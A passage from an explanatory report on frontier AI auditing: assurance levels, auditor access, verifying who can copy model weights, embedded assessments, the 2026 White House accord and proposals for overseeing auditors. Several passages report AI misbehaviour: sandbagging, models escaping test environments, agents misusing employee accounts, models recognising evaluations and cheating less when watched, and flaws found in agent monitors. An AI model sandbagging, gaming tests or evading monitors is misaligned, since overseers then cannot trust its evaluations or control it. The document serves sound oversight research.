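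| Rough cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests and reads documents but largely takes the company's word for everything else. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields. In their example of an AAL-1 conclusion, a three-week evaluation through an API found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Quoting that finding without the time limit and the type of access would overstate it.

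An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, remove the safeguards, and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They also compare the written release procedure with what staff say happened, and check that the model on sale is the one they examined. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical.

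At AAL-3, everything the developer does is in scope by default. Auditors follow training runs and release decisions as they happen. They also use compute accounting, which tracks how the developer used its chips, to look for undisclosed training runs. Someone other than the developer must pay the auditors. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

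AAL-4 uses methods from arms control and is meant for parties that expect each other to cheat. For example, the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. Separate teams would check the same facts, inspectors would arrive unannounced, and engineers would destroy sample chips to look for tampering.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

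### Access and secrets

Black-box access, which most outside testers have, shows only the model's answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model reached an answer, such as its intermediate reasoning or the raw scores for possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, architecture and training data.

Even *Frontier AI Auditing* is inconsistent about the boundary between black-box and gray-box access. Its glossary lists intermediate reasoning and raw scores as examples of gray-box access, but its table of levels includes both at AAL-1, which is supposed to be black-box. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditor saw.

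Deeper access exposes more of the developer's secrets. The simplest protections are physical and legal. Auditors can work at the developer's offices on monitored company devices, under confidentiality agreements with penalties for breaches. The developer can also divide sensitive material among several auditors so that no auditor sees all of it. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms", isolated environments where a few approved people examine a rival's confidential data.

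*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests two tiers of access. General auditors would read policies and board papers on ordinary company systems. Technical specialists would examine weights and detailed security records in a clean room with no outside network connection, no clipboard access and a log of all their activity. To see the most sensitive items, such as the encryption keys for the weights, the specialists would have to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters. OpenAI has used a milder version of this approach, letting Apollo Research inspect the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a limited time and with a limited number of queries.

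Auditors also have secrets to protect, mainly their test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried using software and secure chips to hide the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography, could eventually go further by letting a company prove a specific statement about private data without revealing anything else. They still take too much computing power to be practical at scale. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed this and related methods in May 2026, according to FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

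### Who can copy the weights?

If a developer claims that only fifty named staff can copy its best model's weights, an auditor cannot confirm this by testing the model. Access to the weights depends on file permissions, physical security and people.

At AAL-1, the auditor asks for the list of people with access, compares it with the organisation chart and asks the head of security how people are added to it. This would expose a blatant problem, such as a written policy that gives the whole research department access. Otherwise, the auditor can report only that the company stated the number and that nothing the auditor saw contradicted it.

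At AAL-2, the auditor obtains the actual permission settings for a sample of the systems that store weights. They might find accounts of people who changed jobs last year, or a shared account whose password a dozen engineers know. They would also ask staff how someone gets access in a hurry. But if the developer keeps copies of the weights in 20 places and one has overly broad permissions, an auditor who examines five at random has a 75% chance of missing it.

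An AAL-3 auditor can look at all 20 copies of the weights, including backups, old checkpoints and copies in a customer's data centre. Automated monitoring alerts the auditor whenever someone new gains permission to access them. But the auditor still has to trust the monitoring, because an administrator who can edit the logs could copy the weights and erase the record. Brundage and colleagues also give the example of carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which is simple to do, hard to detect and potentially disastrous.

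AAL-4 is meant to close these gaps. Nobody can alter the logs without leaving a trace, and the hardware provides signed evidence of its configuration. A second team independently compiles its own inventory, and employees can earn a reward for reporting a theft. Testers might also try to remove a dummy file as large as the real weights to see whether anyone notices.

At any level of audit, an auditor checking a developer's claim that only fifty people can copy a model's weights must first settle what "can copy" means. An engineer who isn't on the access list but can add names to it could get the weights within minutes, and an AI agent running under a listed employee's account might too. The developer may not have counted either. Even a perfect audit of the claim wouldn't show whether fifty people is few enough.

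### Why audit the whole company?

The weights claim shows why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine companies as well as models. Auditors who examine only models can make the abstraction errors described earlier, mistaking one part of a developer's work for the whole. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor combine evidence about models and their safeguards, computing hardware, and governance.

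Each kind of evidence helps auditors assess the others. For example, auditors can learn from interviews whether staff wrote a risk assessment freely or under pressure to approve a release, which affects how far to trust the document.

The break-in at Hugging Face has since strengthened the argument, because an audit limited to released products would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased model or the missing monitoring.

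A company-wide audit needs experts in security, biology, machine learning and corporate governance, and few organisations have them all. The lead auditor would therefore hire specialists and take responsibility for the overall conclusion. No agreed method exists for combining, say, excellent security and weak alignment testing into one judgement, and Brundage and colleagues call for research on this. Until there is such a method, a separate assurance level for each area would probably be more informative than one for the whole company.

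### When findings expire

Auditors would list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, the safeguards and the ways customers can use the model. If a condition changed, they would flag or downgrade the finding until someone had reviewed it. They would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and incidents as they occurred. Automated tools would monitor the live product continuously.

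For the weights claim, the conditions might include the list of storage sites and the rule for granting access. If an engineer left and a named replacement took over, the auditor would only need to update the list of people with access. If the developer put a copy of the weights in a new data centre, the finding would lapse until someone checked the site.

Deciding which changes matter for a model's behaviour is much harder. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it affects their opinion, but there is no consensus on how much a model must change before an auditor should reassess it. Too low a threshold will keep findings under review most of the time, while too high a threshold will leave people relying on findings that no longer describe the model.

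Auditors also need to know when a model has changed. Developers could warn them in advance, and auditors could regularly query the public model for signs that its weights have changed. Brundage and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied whether such checks reliably detect changes to a model's standing instructions or filters. They also suggest fitting data centres with one-way links that send out a small, agreed amount of information but can't carry commands in. An auditor could then confirm that the chips were still running an approved model and not training a new one.

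### Trials and a rival scheme

Evaluators have since tried embedded assessments, in which they work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

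Neither case exactly matches a level on the scale. The access went beyond AAL-1 in one area, but the work was much shorter and narrower than AAL-2 requires. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic's research speed came closer to AAL-2, but it also covered only one subject.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously and to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment. Evaluators would see whatever the company's own risk assessors see, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing a request. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Like AAL-3, this arrangement is continuous, but it covers much less of the company. It may be a more practical starting point, because a small team can learn a few systems well.

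*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, provides a report template, interview questions for everyone from company leaders to the people a system affects, and a "maturity matrix" that compares the system with good practice at each stage of development. The matrix describes the quality of the work, whereas an AAL describes the strength of the auditor's evidence. A developer could score well on the matrix in a shallow audit, or badly in a deep one, so a reader would ideally have both the matrix results and the AAL.

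Kim and colleagues tried their scheme on a tool that labels business documents and another that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. Neither tool was a frontier model. The researchers also interviewed six experts, and found early signs that the scheme was usable and could reveal problems specific to each system. They use "audit" only for a check of outcomes, usually after release, and "assurance" for broader work that also examines how people built the system and helps them improve it. By these definitions, much of what Brundage and colleagues call auditing would be assurance.

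### Auditors on the company's payroll

A developer can also set up an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board, as listed companies and banks routinely do. Frontier developers that sign the EU's code of practice have a reason to consider one, because they must make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages severe risks adequately. Gomez and colleagues compare the main ways to organise such a team.

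| Decision | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | Models, the systems around them, or governance | Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger but cost the most and go out of date fastest |
| Who does the work | Employees, an outside firm, or a mixture | Employees keep secrets inside the company; outsiders look more independent |
| How often | Yearly, quarterly, when needed, or continuously | Frequent audits stay current but take up the time of safety staff |
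| What auditors may see | Anything from organisation charts to model weights | Sensitive material supports stronger conclusions but does more harm if it leaks |

They favour having an employee run the audit programme and bring in outside specialists. The employee can examine the most sensitive material personally and show the specialists only what they need. Companies can change the arrangement as they grow. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

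Governance audits are the cheapest option, but good paperwork can hide technical failures. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, yet attackers exploited a known flaw that it had failed to fix. Gomez and colleagues treat yearly audits as a baseline for the highest risks and add rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Internal auditors should offer only limited assurance, and explain why, if the company won't let them see technical evidence.

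The paper is a design exercise, and its sample audit plan and findings are invented. In one finding, a company deletes conversation logs under its normal retention policy before anyone has investigated an incident. The auditors recommend keeping logs of flagged sessions for longer, such as 90 days. An outside auditor arriving a year later could not recover the missing logs, but an internal team might fix the policy before the next incident.

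Outside auditors could use an internal team's records in other ways. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking whether the model the company tested is identical to the one it released, whether the safety framework ever changed a decision, and whether any release went ahead despite recorded objections. An outsider could repeat some of these checks and, if the results matched the internal team's, rely more on the rest. For the weights claim, the internal team might review permissions every month, and the outside auditor could choose three months and redo those reviews from the original data.

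The outsider should choose the sample and speak to the internal auditors without managers present. Even then, managers who deceived the internal team might deceive the outsider with the same records. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. Gomez and colleagues warn against letting staff audit controls they recently helped design.

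### Cost, leaks and conflicts of interest

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the lower levels. Even the smallest company that Illinois requires to hire an auditor would spend only a tiny share of its revenue on a $1 million audit. The $5 million estimate for the upper levels looks low. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, that pays for about twelve people, who would have to follow every major training run and release at a large company.

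Qualified auditors are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues hope to train academic researchers and let specialists contribute to audits without leading them, but this will take time.

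Leaks are a serious risk because outsiders with access to weights or research methods become targets for thieves. Charnock and colleagues think working on site is less risky than sending the same material elsewhere, though evaluators may also come across secrets unrelated to their task. They suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them and making them wait before joining a competitor. Auditors can also avoid access they don't need. To check who can copy the weights, for example, they need the permission records but not the weights themselves.

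Working on site creates a different problem. Chiodo says that auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks become friends with the people they should criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so they should still work with staff. Developers could rotate the auditors, or a second team that never works on site could recheck some of their findings.

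A model may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko reports that the research lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who they appeared to be talking to. The average effect was small, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. An embedded evaluator using an employee's account could therefore see more careful behaviour than the public does. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not. White-box access might help to detect such differences in behaviour, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

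The scale's top two levels weren't achievable when it was published, but Brundage and colleagues argue that companies and researchers should begin trials before they need such strong assurance, and that AAL-1 and AAL-2 are useful in the meantime. Readers can also use the higher levels to see what an AAL-2 audit leaves out. The dates of early and late 2027 depended on large investments soon after January 2026, so they were closer to targets than forecasts.

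Some of the people who proposed the scale could gain from a larger market for audits. AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier auditing, has raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI developers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the institute isn't trying to become the auditor, though it plans some pilot audits.

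These interests are a reason to scrutinise the recommendation that every frontier developer be audited. They matter less for the descriptions of what each level can miss, because these give buyers reasons to doubt a cheap audit. The proposal would restrict its authors' own organisations, because it bars lead auditors from holding shares in the developer and, at AAL-3 and above, bars payment by the developer. A good test of the scale would be to give two unconnected teams the same access to the same company and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

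## Who should set the standards and oversee the auditors?

In the United States, developers have so far made most of these decisions themselves. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that each would bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. Three of them were already planning their own standards body. Other proposals would let a neutral body choose the auditor, put auditors under a regulator like the PCAOB, or first turn AI auditing into a profession with its own qualifications.

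| Design | Who writes the rules | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | The company | Presumably the company | A committee of the company's board | The company fixes the problem; no penalty |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A body that the companies set up | Not announced, but the body would certify auditors | Probably the companies | Not announced | Powers not announced |
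| Overseer like the PCAOB | A board under government supervision | The company's independent directors | The company pays the auditor, and a compulsory fee funds the board | The public reads the opinion; the board can inspect the evidence | The board can punish the auditor |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, for auditors | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Presumably the developer and the clearinghouse | A weak auditor gets no accreditation |
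| British plan | A consortium of professional and standards bodies, for auditors | The client | The client | The client | Nothing yet, because the code of ethics is voluntary |

The accord and the Standards Authority deal with what developers must do, while the clearinghouse, the British plan and an overseer like the PCAOB deal mainly with auditors. Under those last three, somebody else would still have to decide what a developer must do to pass an audit.

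### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the signing followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments.

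The text fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, quotes or closely paraphrases most of it. Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
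2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Suppose a company has software that keeps AI agents off the internet during tests. Engineers build and run it, the internal team tries to get past it, and the outside auditor repeats some of those attempts and adds others. If the auditor finds a flaw that the engineers already knew about, the board committee should hear about it even if the engineers' managers would prefer otherwise. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar reporting line for internal audit, so this part of the accord follows established practice in other industries.

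The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duties, though the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, have not signed, and neither has any Chinese developer.

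### An auditor by December 31

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments the White House published that evening. By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to convene the independent board committee to review compliance. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, made these commitments in xAI's place.

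The dates allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor could use that month to advise on the standards, which might improve them, but it would then be auditing its own advice.

The schedule sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Faisal points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. The companies agreed the dates only four weeks before the first one, and Brundage and colleagues found that few organisations could examine a frontier developer in depth. Some companies may name an evaluator they already work with. That would be quick, and the evaluator would know the company's systems, but outsiders would learn little from the announcement unless the company also described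 the terms.

The task force has taken a sterner tone than the accord. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that in October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding, and a company that reports nothing breaks no rule in it.

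### Who counts as an auditor, and what do they check?

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited assessors, but the gaps she describes are real.

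A company could hire a large accounting firm, a cybersecurity consultancy or a small research group like METR as its auditor. Desai thinks an audit needs the expertise of both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. An accounting firm might confirm that every release had the right signatures but fail to notice that the biological tests were too easy. A research group might find the weak tests but have no experience of tracing a decision through board papers.

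An assessor's independence could mean anything from owning no shares in the client to having no commercial relationship with it. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then assesses them. Such a firm could be honest and still overlook its own mistakes. An assessor with no financial ties could still agree to leave the biggest risks out of scope, and customers might then mistake a favourable report for a verdict on the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to have someone else review the quality of their work.

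The accord is weakest on criteria. Auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer designs its monitoring software to read a random 1% of its internal agents' sessions. If an auditor confirms that the software reads 1%, the control is operating as intended. Yet if an agent misbehaves in 20 sessions, the software has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of missing all of them. An auditor applying an outside criterion could object that 1% is too little, but under the accord's wording that would be advice rather than a finding.

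This resembles the problem with the Illinois audit, which largely tests the developer against its own promises. Illinois at least requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, whereas the accord names only the board committee as a recipient. The accord says that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, but a customer can't judge an audit from the fact that a company commissioned one.

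The internal standards due by January 31 could fill some of these gaps, but each company will write its own. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly, so they might adopt similar standards, but the standards might also differ as much as their safety frameworks do.

### A standards body run by developers

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the strongest models before their release. He modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would have to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale tests.

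Later that month, The Information reported that the companies had tentatively named their planned standards body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As Stan explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would write standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. In late September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Their working group had discussed several well-known people as possible chief executives, but the companies had not set out the body's enforcement powers.

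The plan now lacks federal oversight, a central feature of FINRA. The companies originally wanted it, but the idea stalled when a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. FINRA answers to the SEC, and brokerage firms generally can't leave it, but a developer that disliked a ruling by the Standards Authority could resign and keep selling its models.

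The authority would have little influence unless membership were valuable. If insurers charged non-members more, or large customers insisted on a certified auditor, leaving would cost a developer money. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, relies partly on such pressure, but it also has a government regulator behind it. Without similar backing, the authority would be weakest when a member had a very profitable model ready and the tests went badly.

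The authority could also harm competitors who have no say in its rules. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but questions who will write them, who can take part and whose interests they will serve. Cohere has its own interest here because it competes with these companies, but its concern is reasonable. A required $5 million testing programme would cost a developer earning $500 million a year 1% of its revenue, and one earning $50 billion 0.01%. The largest developers could therefore gain an advantage from the rule even if they supported it in good faith.

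The authority could reduce this problem by setting stricter requirements for more dangerous models, whatever the developer's size, and by giving smaller companies and independent scientists votes on its rules.

Elon Musk has suggested a simpler arrangement, in which rival companies test each other's models before release (Abdullahi (2026), in *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan*). An auditor paid by the client may be too lenient, whereas a competitor gains by finding a fault that delays the release. Rivals would therefore look hard for problems, but they might exaggerate them, and developers would be reluctant to show a competitor their training methods or unreleased research. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exercise avoided that difficulty by covering only models that customers could already use. Rival testing might work well for models, but someone else would still have to audit the companies.

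### Overseeing the auditors

A government could let developers hire their own auditors but inspect the auditors' work, as the PCAOB does for auditors of public companies. An AI equivalent would register audit firms and set rules for how they plan audits, what evidence they need and how they report. Its inspectors would review finished audits. If an auditor had stated that a developer monitored every training run, for example, inspectors might ask for the logs supporting that statement and check whether they covered every run. If they didn't, the overseer could fine the audit firm or bar it from further audits. Obernolte and Trahan's draft federal bill includes part of this design, as it would require auditors to hold a federal licence, which they could lose.

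Inspection gives auditors a reason to do careful work even when a client would prefer them not to, but the client still chooses and pays them. Frontier AI also has few audits to inspect. The PCAOB inspects hundreds of audits a year, enough to compare firms and look for trends. If the six signatories of the accord each have one audit a year, a single bad audit would change the failure rate by 17 percentage points. An AI overseer could inspect every audit instead of a sample, provided it had staff who understood frontier models and could keep developers' secrets.

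The Federation of American Scientists published a more ambitious proposal the day before the White House accord. In it, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh complain that AI safety claims rest entirely on developers' own evaluations or on assessors that developers choose. This overlooks the tests by government institutes, but it is a fair description of most outside reviews. They propose that a federal clearinghouse stand between the two sides:

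- The clearinghouse accredits auditors against minimum standards, and the government oversees the audit firms directly.
- Developers that join the scheme pay fees, which finance the audits and help new firms enter the market.
- The clearinghouse assigns an auditor to each audit, so that developers can't pick a lenient one.

An auditor would no longer risk losing a client by reporting bad news. Duflo and colleagues' trial in Gujarat gives some support for this approach, although it combined neutral assignment and central payment with systematic re-checks. Garcia and Siegel Singh's proposal also addresses the shortage of auditors more directly than most others. A new firm with good staff but no reputation could get its first audit through the clearinghouse, whereas a developer choosing for itself would probably prefer a firm its investors recognised.

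The main weakness is that developers could stay out of a voluntary scheme, whereas the plants in Gujarat couldn't refuse the auditor assigned to them. Companies that expect a bad report are the most likely to stay out, and each one that does leaves less money for the rest. Congress could make the fee much less voluntary by requiring membership for government contracts or for releasing the most capable models.

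Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that two Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight. *Loper Bright* limits how far courts defer to agencies' interpretations of the law, and *Slaughter* concerns the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. They propose that agencies supervise private auditors instead of doing the audits. But if politicians can pressure an agency, they can also pressure a federal clearinghouse that decides which firms may audit and who audits whom. Assigning auditors by a fixed rule, such as a public random draw among accredited firms without conflicts of interest, would leave less room for interference than letting officials decide case by case.

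### Britain's plan for an auditing profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chooses the first for now.

Certifying a process would mean, for example, giving a quality mark to an auditor's method of testing for bias. This would make audits more consistent and might help British firms sell abroad, but according to the roadmap, it could also imply agreement on methods where none exists. Certification is also slow. Certifying a cybersecurity product under the Common Criteria, an established international scheme, took six months to a year on average, and by then an AI auditor might want to use a different method. It would be hard to write one set of requirements for accrediting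 firms because their services vary so much.

The plan starts with a consortium of professional bodies and organisations that work on quality and standards. In its first year, the consortium is supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that AI assurance requires, and work out what information assessors need from their clients. It can then develop a professional certificate or register, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance. Britain took a similar approach in cybersecurity, where a council sets standards of competence for different specialisms.

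The UK government launched the consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the chartered institute for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026.

The plan covers AI in general, including tools that lenders, hospitals and employers use. The roadmap counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which employs an estimated 12,500 people. Most of these companies presumably have no experience of auditing a frontier developer. Buyers also have little help telling good services from bad. None of the certificates in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by Britain's national accreditation service.

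For frontier audits, the list of information needs may be more useful than the certificate. Assessors told the government that they often couldn't get the information they needed, sometimes because clients feared revealing too much. An agreed list for each kind of audit would let an auditor show that a request for training logs was normal, and would make a refusal easier to explain in the report. Without such a list, even a qualified auditor may still have to accept whatever the client offers. The British government has no immediate plan to make clients follow the list and says only that it will explore ways to put best practice into effect.

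### Should industry or government write the rules?

Developers have much of the expertise. Their staff know how models fail, which tests have become too easy and which records a training run produces. They also have the computing power to test a proposed rule before adopting it, and they can act quickly. The accord's first deadline, for hiring an auditor, comes 93 days after the signing, while Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of its audit requirement. This comparison overstates the accord's speed, because hiring an auditor takes much less time than finishing an audit.

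The same expertise makes it easy for developers to write rules that suit them. They could choose tests that their own models already pass, or define a serious incident so narrowly that few of their own qualify. They could do this in good faith, since people tend to think their own practices are sensible. Their rules also don't bind companies that refuse to join. The public seems sceptical too. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises the question of who would choose the watchdogs in a private system.

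A government can require every developer to take part, demand documents and punish companies that lie. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that voluntary commitments are only a start and real safety will require enforceable standards and independent oversight. In November, California proposed measures including independent monitors for AI labs and emergency shutdowns, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). A monitor with legal powers could demand records that an auditor under the accord could only request.

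But governments often lack the staff to write good technical rules, and their priorities change. Sacks told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic", and its headline summarised his position as *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. An overseer that depended on officials with this view might do very little. Companies can also try to influence governments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to a Trump-aligned political committee. The donation doesn't prove that they influenced any policy, but a public overseer would need protection from this kind of pressure.

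Some officials also worry about who would be responsible if something went wrong. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI developers (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). If an agency approved each model before release, a developer could cite the approval in its defence if it were sued. This is a stronger objection to government approval of models than to government oversight of auditors. The PCAOB, for example, can criticise an audit without endorsing the audited company as an investment.

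The two sides could do different jobs. Developers could draft the technical rules, since they know the most about testing, and a public body could approve, amend or reject them after hearing from smaller companies and outside scientists. FINRA and the SEC already work roughly this way. Choosing the auditor and deciding what happens after a bad report require less knowledge of AI and involve a much greater conflict of interest, so the case for taking those decisions away from developers is stronger. None of the designs in the table does all of this. The clearinghouse comes closest on choosing the auditor, but it would need compulsory membership and a regulator that could act on the findings.

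Trump has said he is considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he hasn't said who would sit on it. In the meantime, the six signatories could use their audit contracts to settle some of the open questions. They could let the auditor set the scope, require it to disclose its other work for the company, and agree to publish its conclusions with a list of what it couldn't examine. They could also ask the auditor to judge whether each control is strong enough, not only whether it operates as intended. If all six used the same terms, by the end of the year they would have a common standard for hiring auditors.

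## Is it too early to standardise?

The signatories of the White House accord could agree within weeks on terms for hiring auditors. Agreeing on what a model must do to pass an audit would be much harder, and there is a serious case for not trying yet. That case rests on four claims: the science of testing is immature, methods go out of date within months, fixed rules encourage gaming and box-ticking, and compliance costs favour large companies. All four have some evidence, but they are much stronger objections to pass marks than to record-keeping rules. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, wants evaluation science and best practice to advance "in parallel to longer-term standards", which leaves open when those standards should arrive.

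### Is the science of testing mature enough?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says the evaluation of advanced AI has "virtually no established standards of best practice". *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) identifies a more basic fault: many evaluators start without stating clearly what they are testing. If two companies each report a score for "cyber ability" without defining the term, putting both scores on the same form won't make them comparable.

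A rule can make testers write down their definitions before they see the results, even if it can't supply good ones. Medical researchers had to start doing something similar before anyone had a complete theory of heart disease, and there is some evidence that it matters. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 57% found that the treatment significantly improved the main outcome. Researchers then had to register that outcome in advance, and only 8% of the 25 later trials found a benefit. The comparison has no control group, and earlier researchers may already have found the treatments that were easiest to prove effective.

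### Models that recognise a test

Standards built on behavioural tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Frontier models are getting better at recognising tests, and better definitions won't solve that problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests of models before their release. AISI found that many of the properties people rely on to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than it expected. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

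The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In a quick, tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

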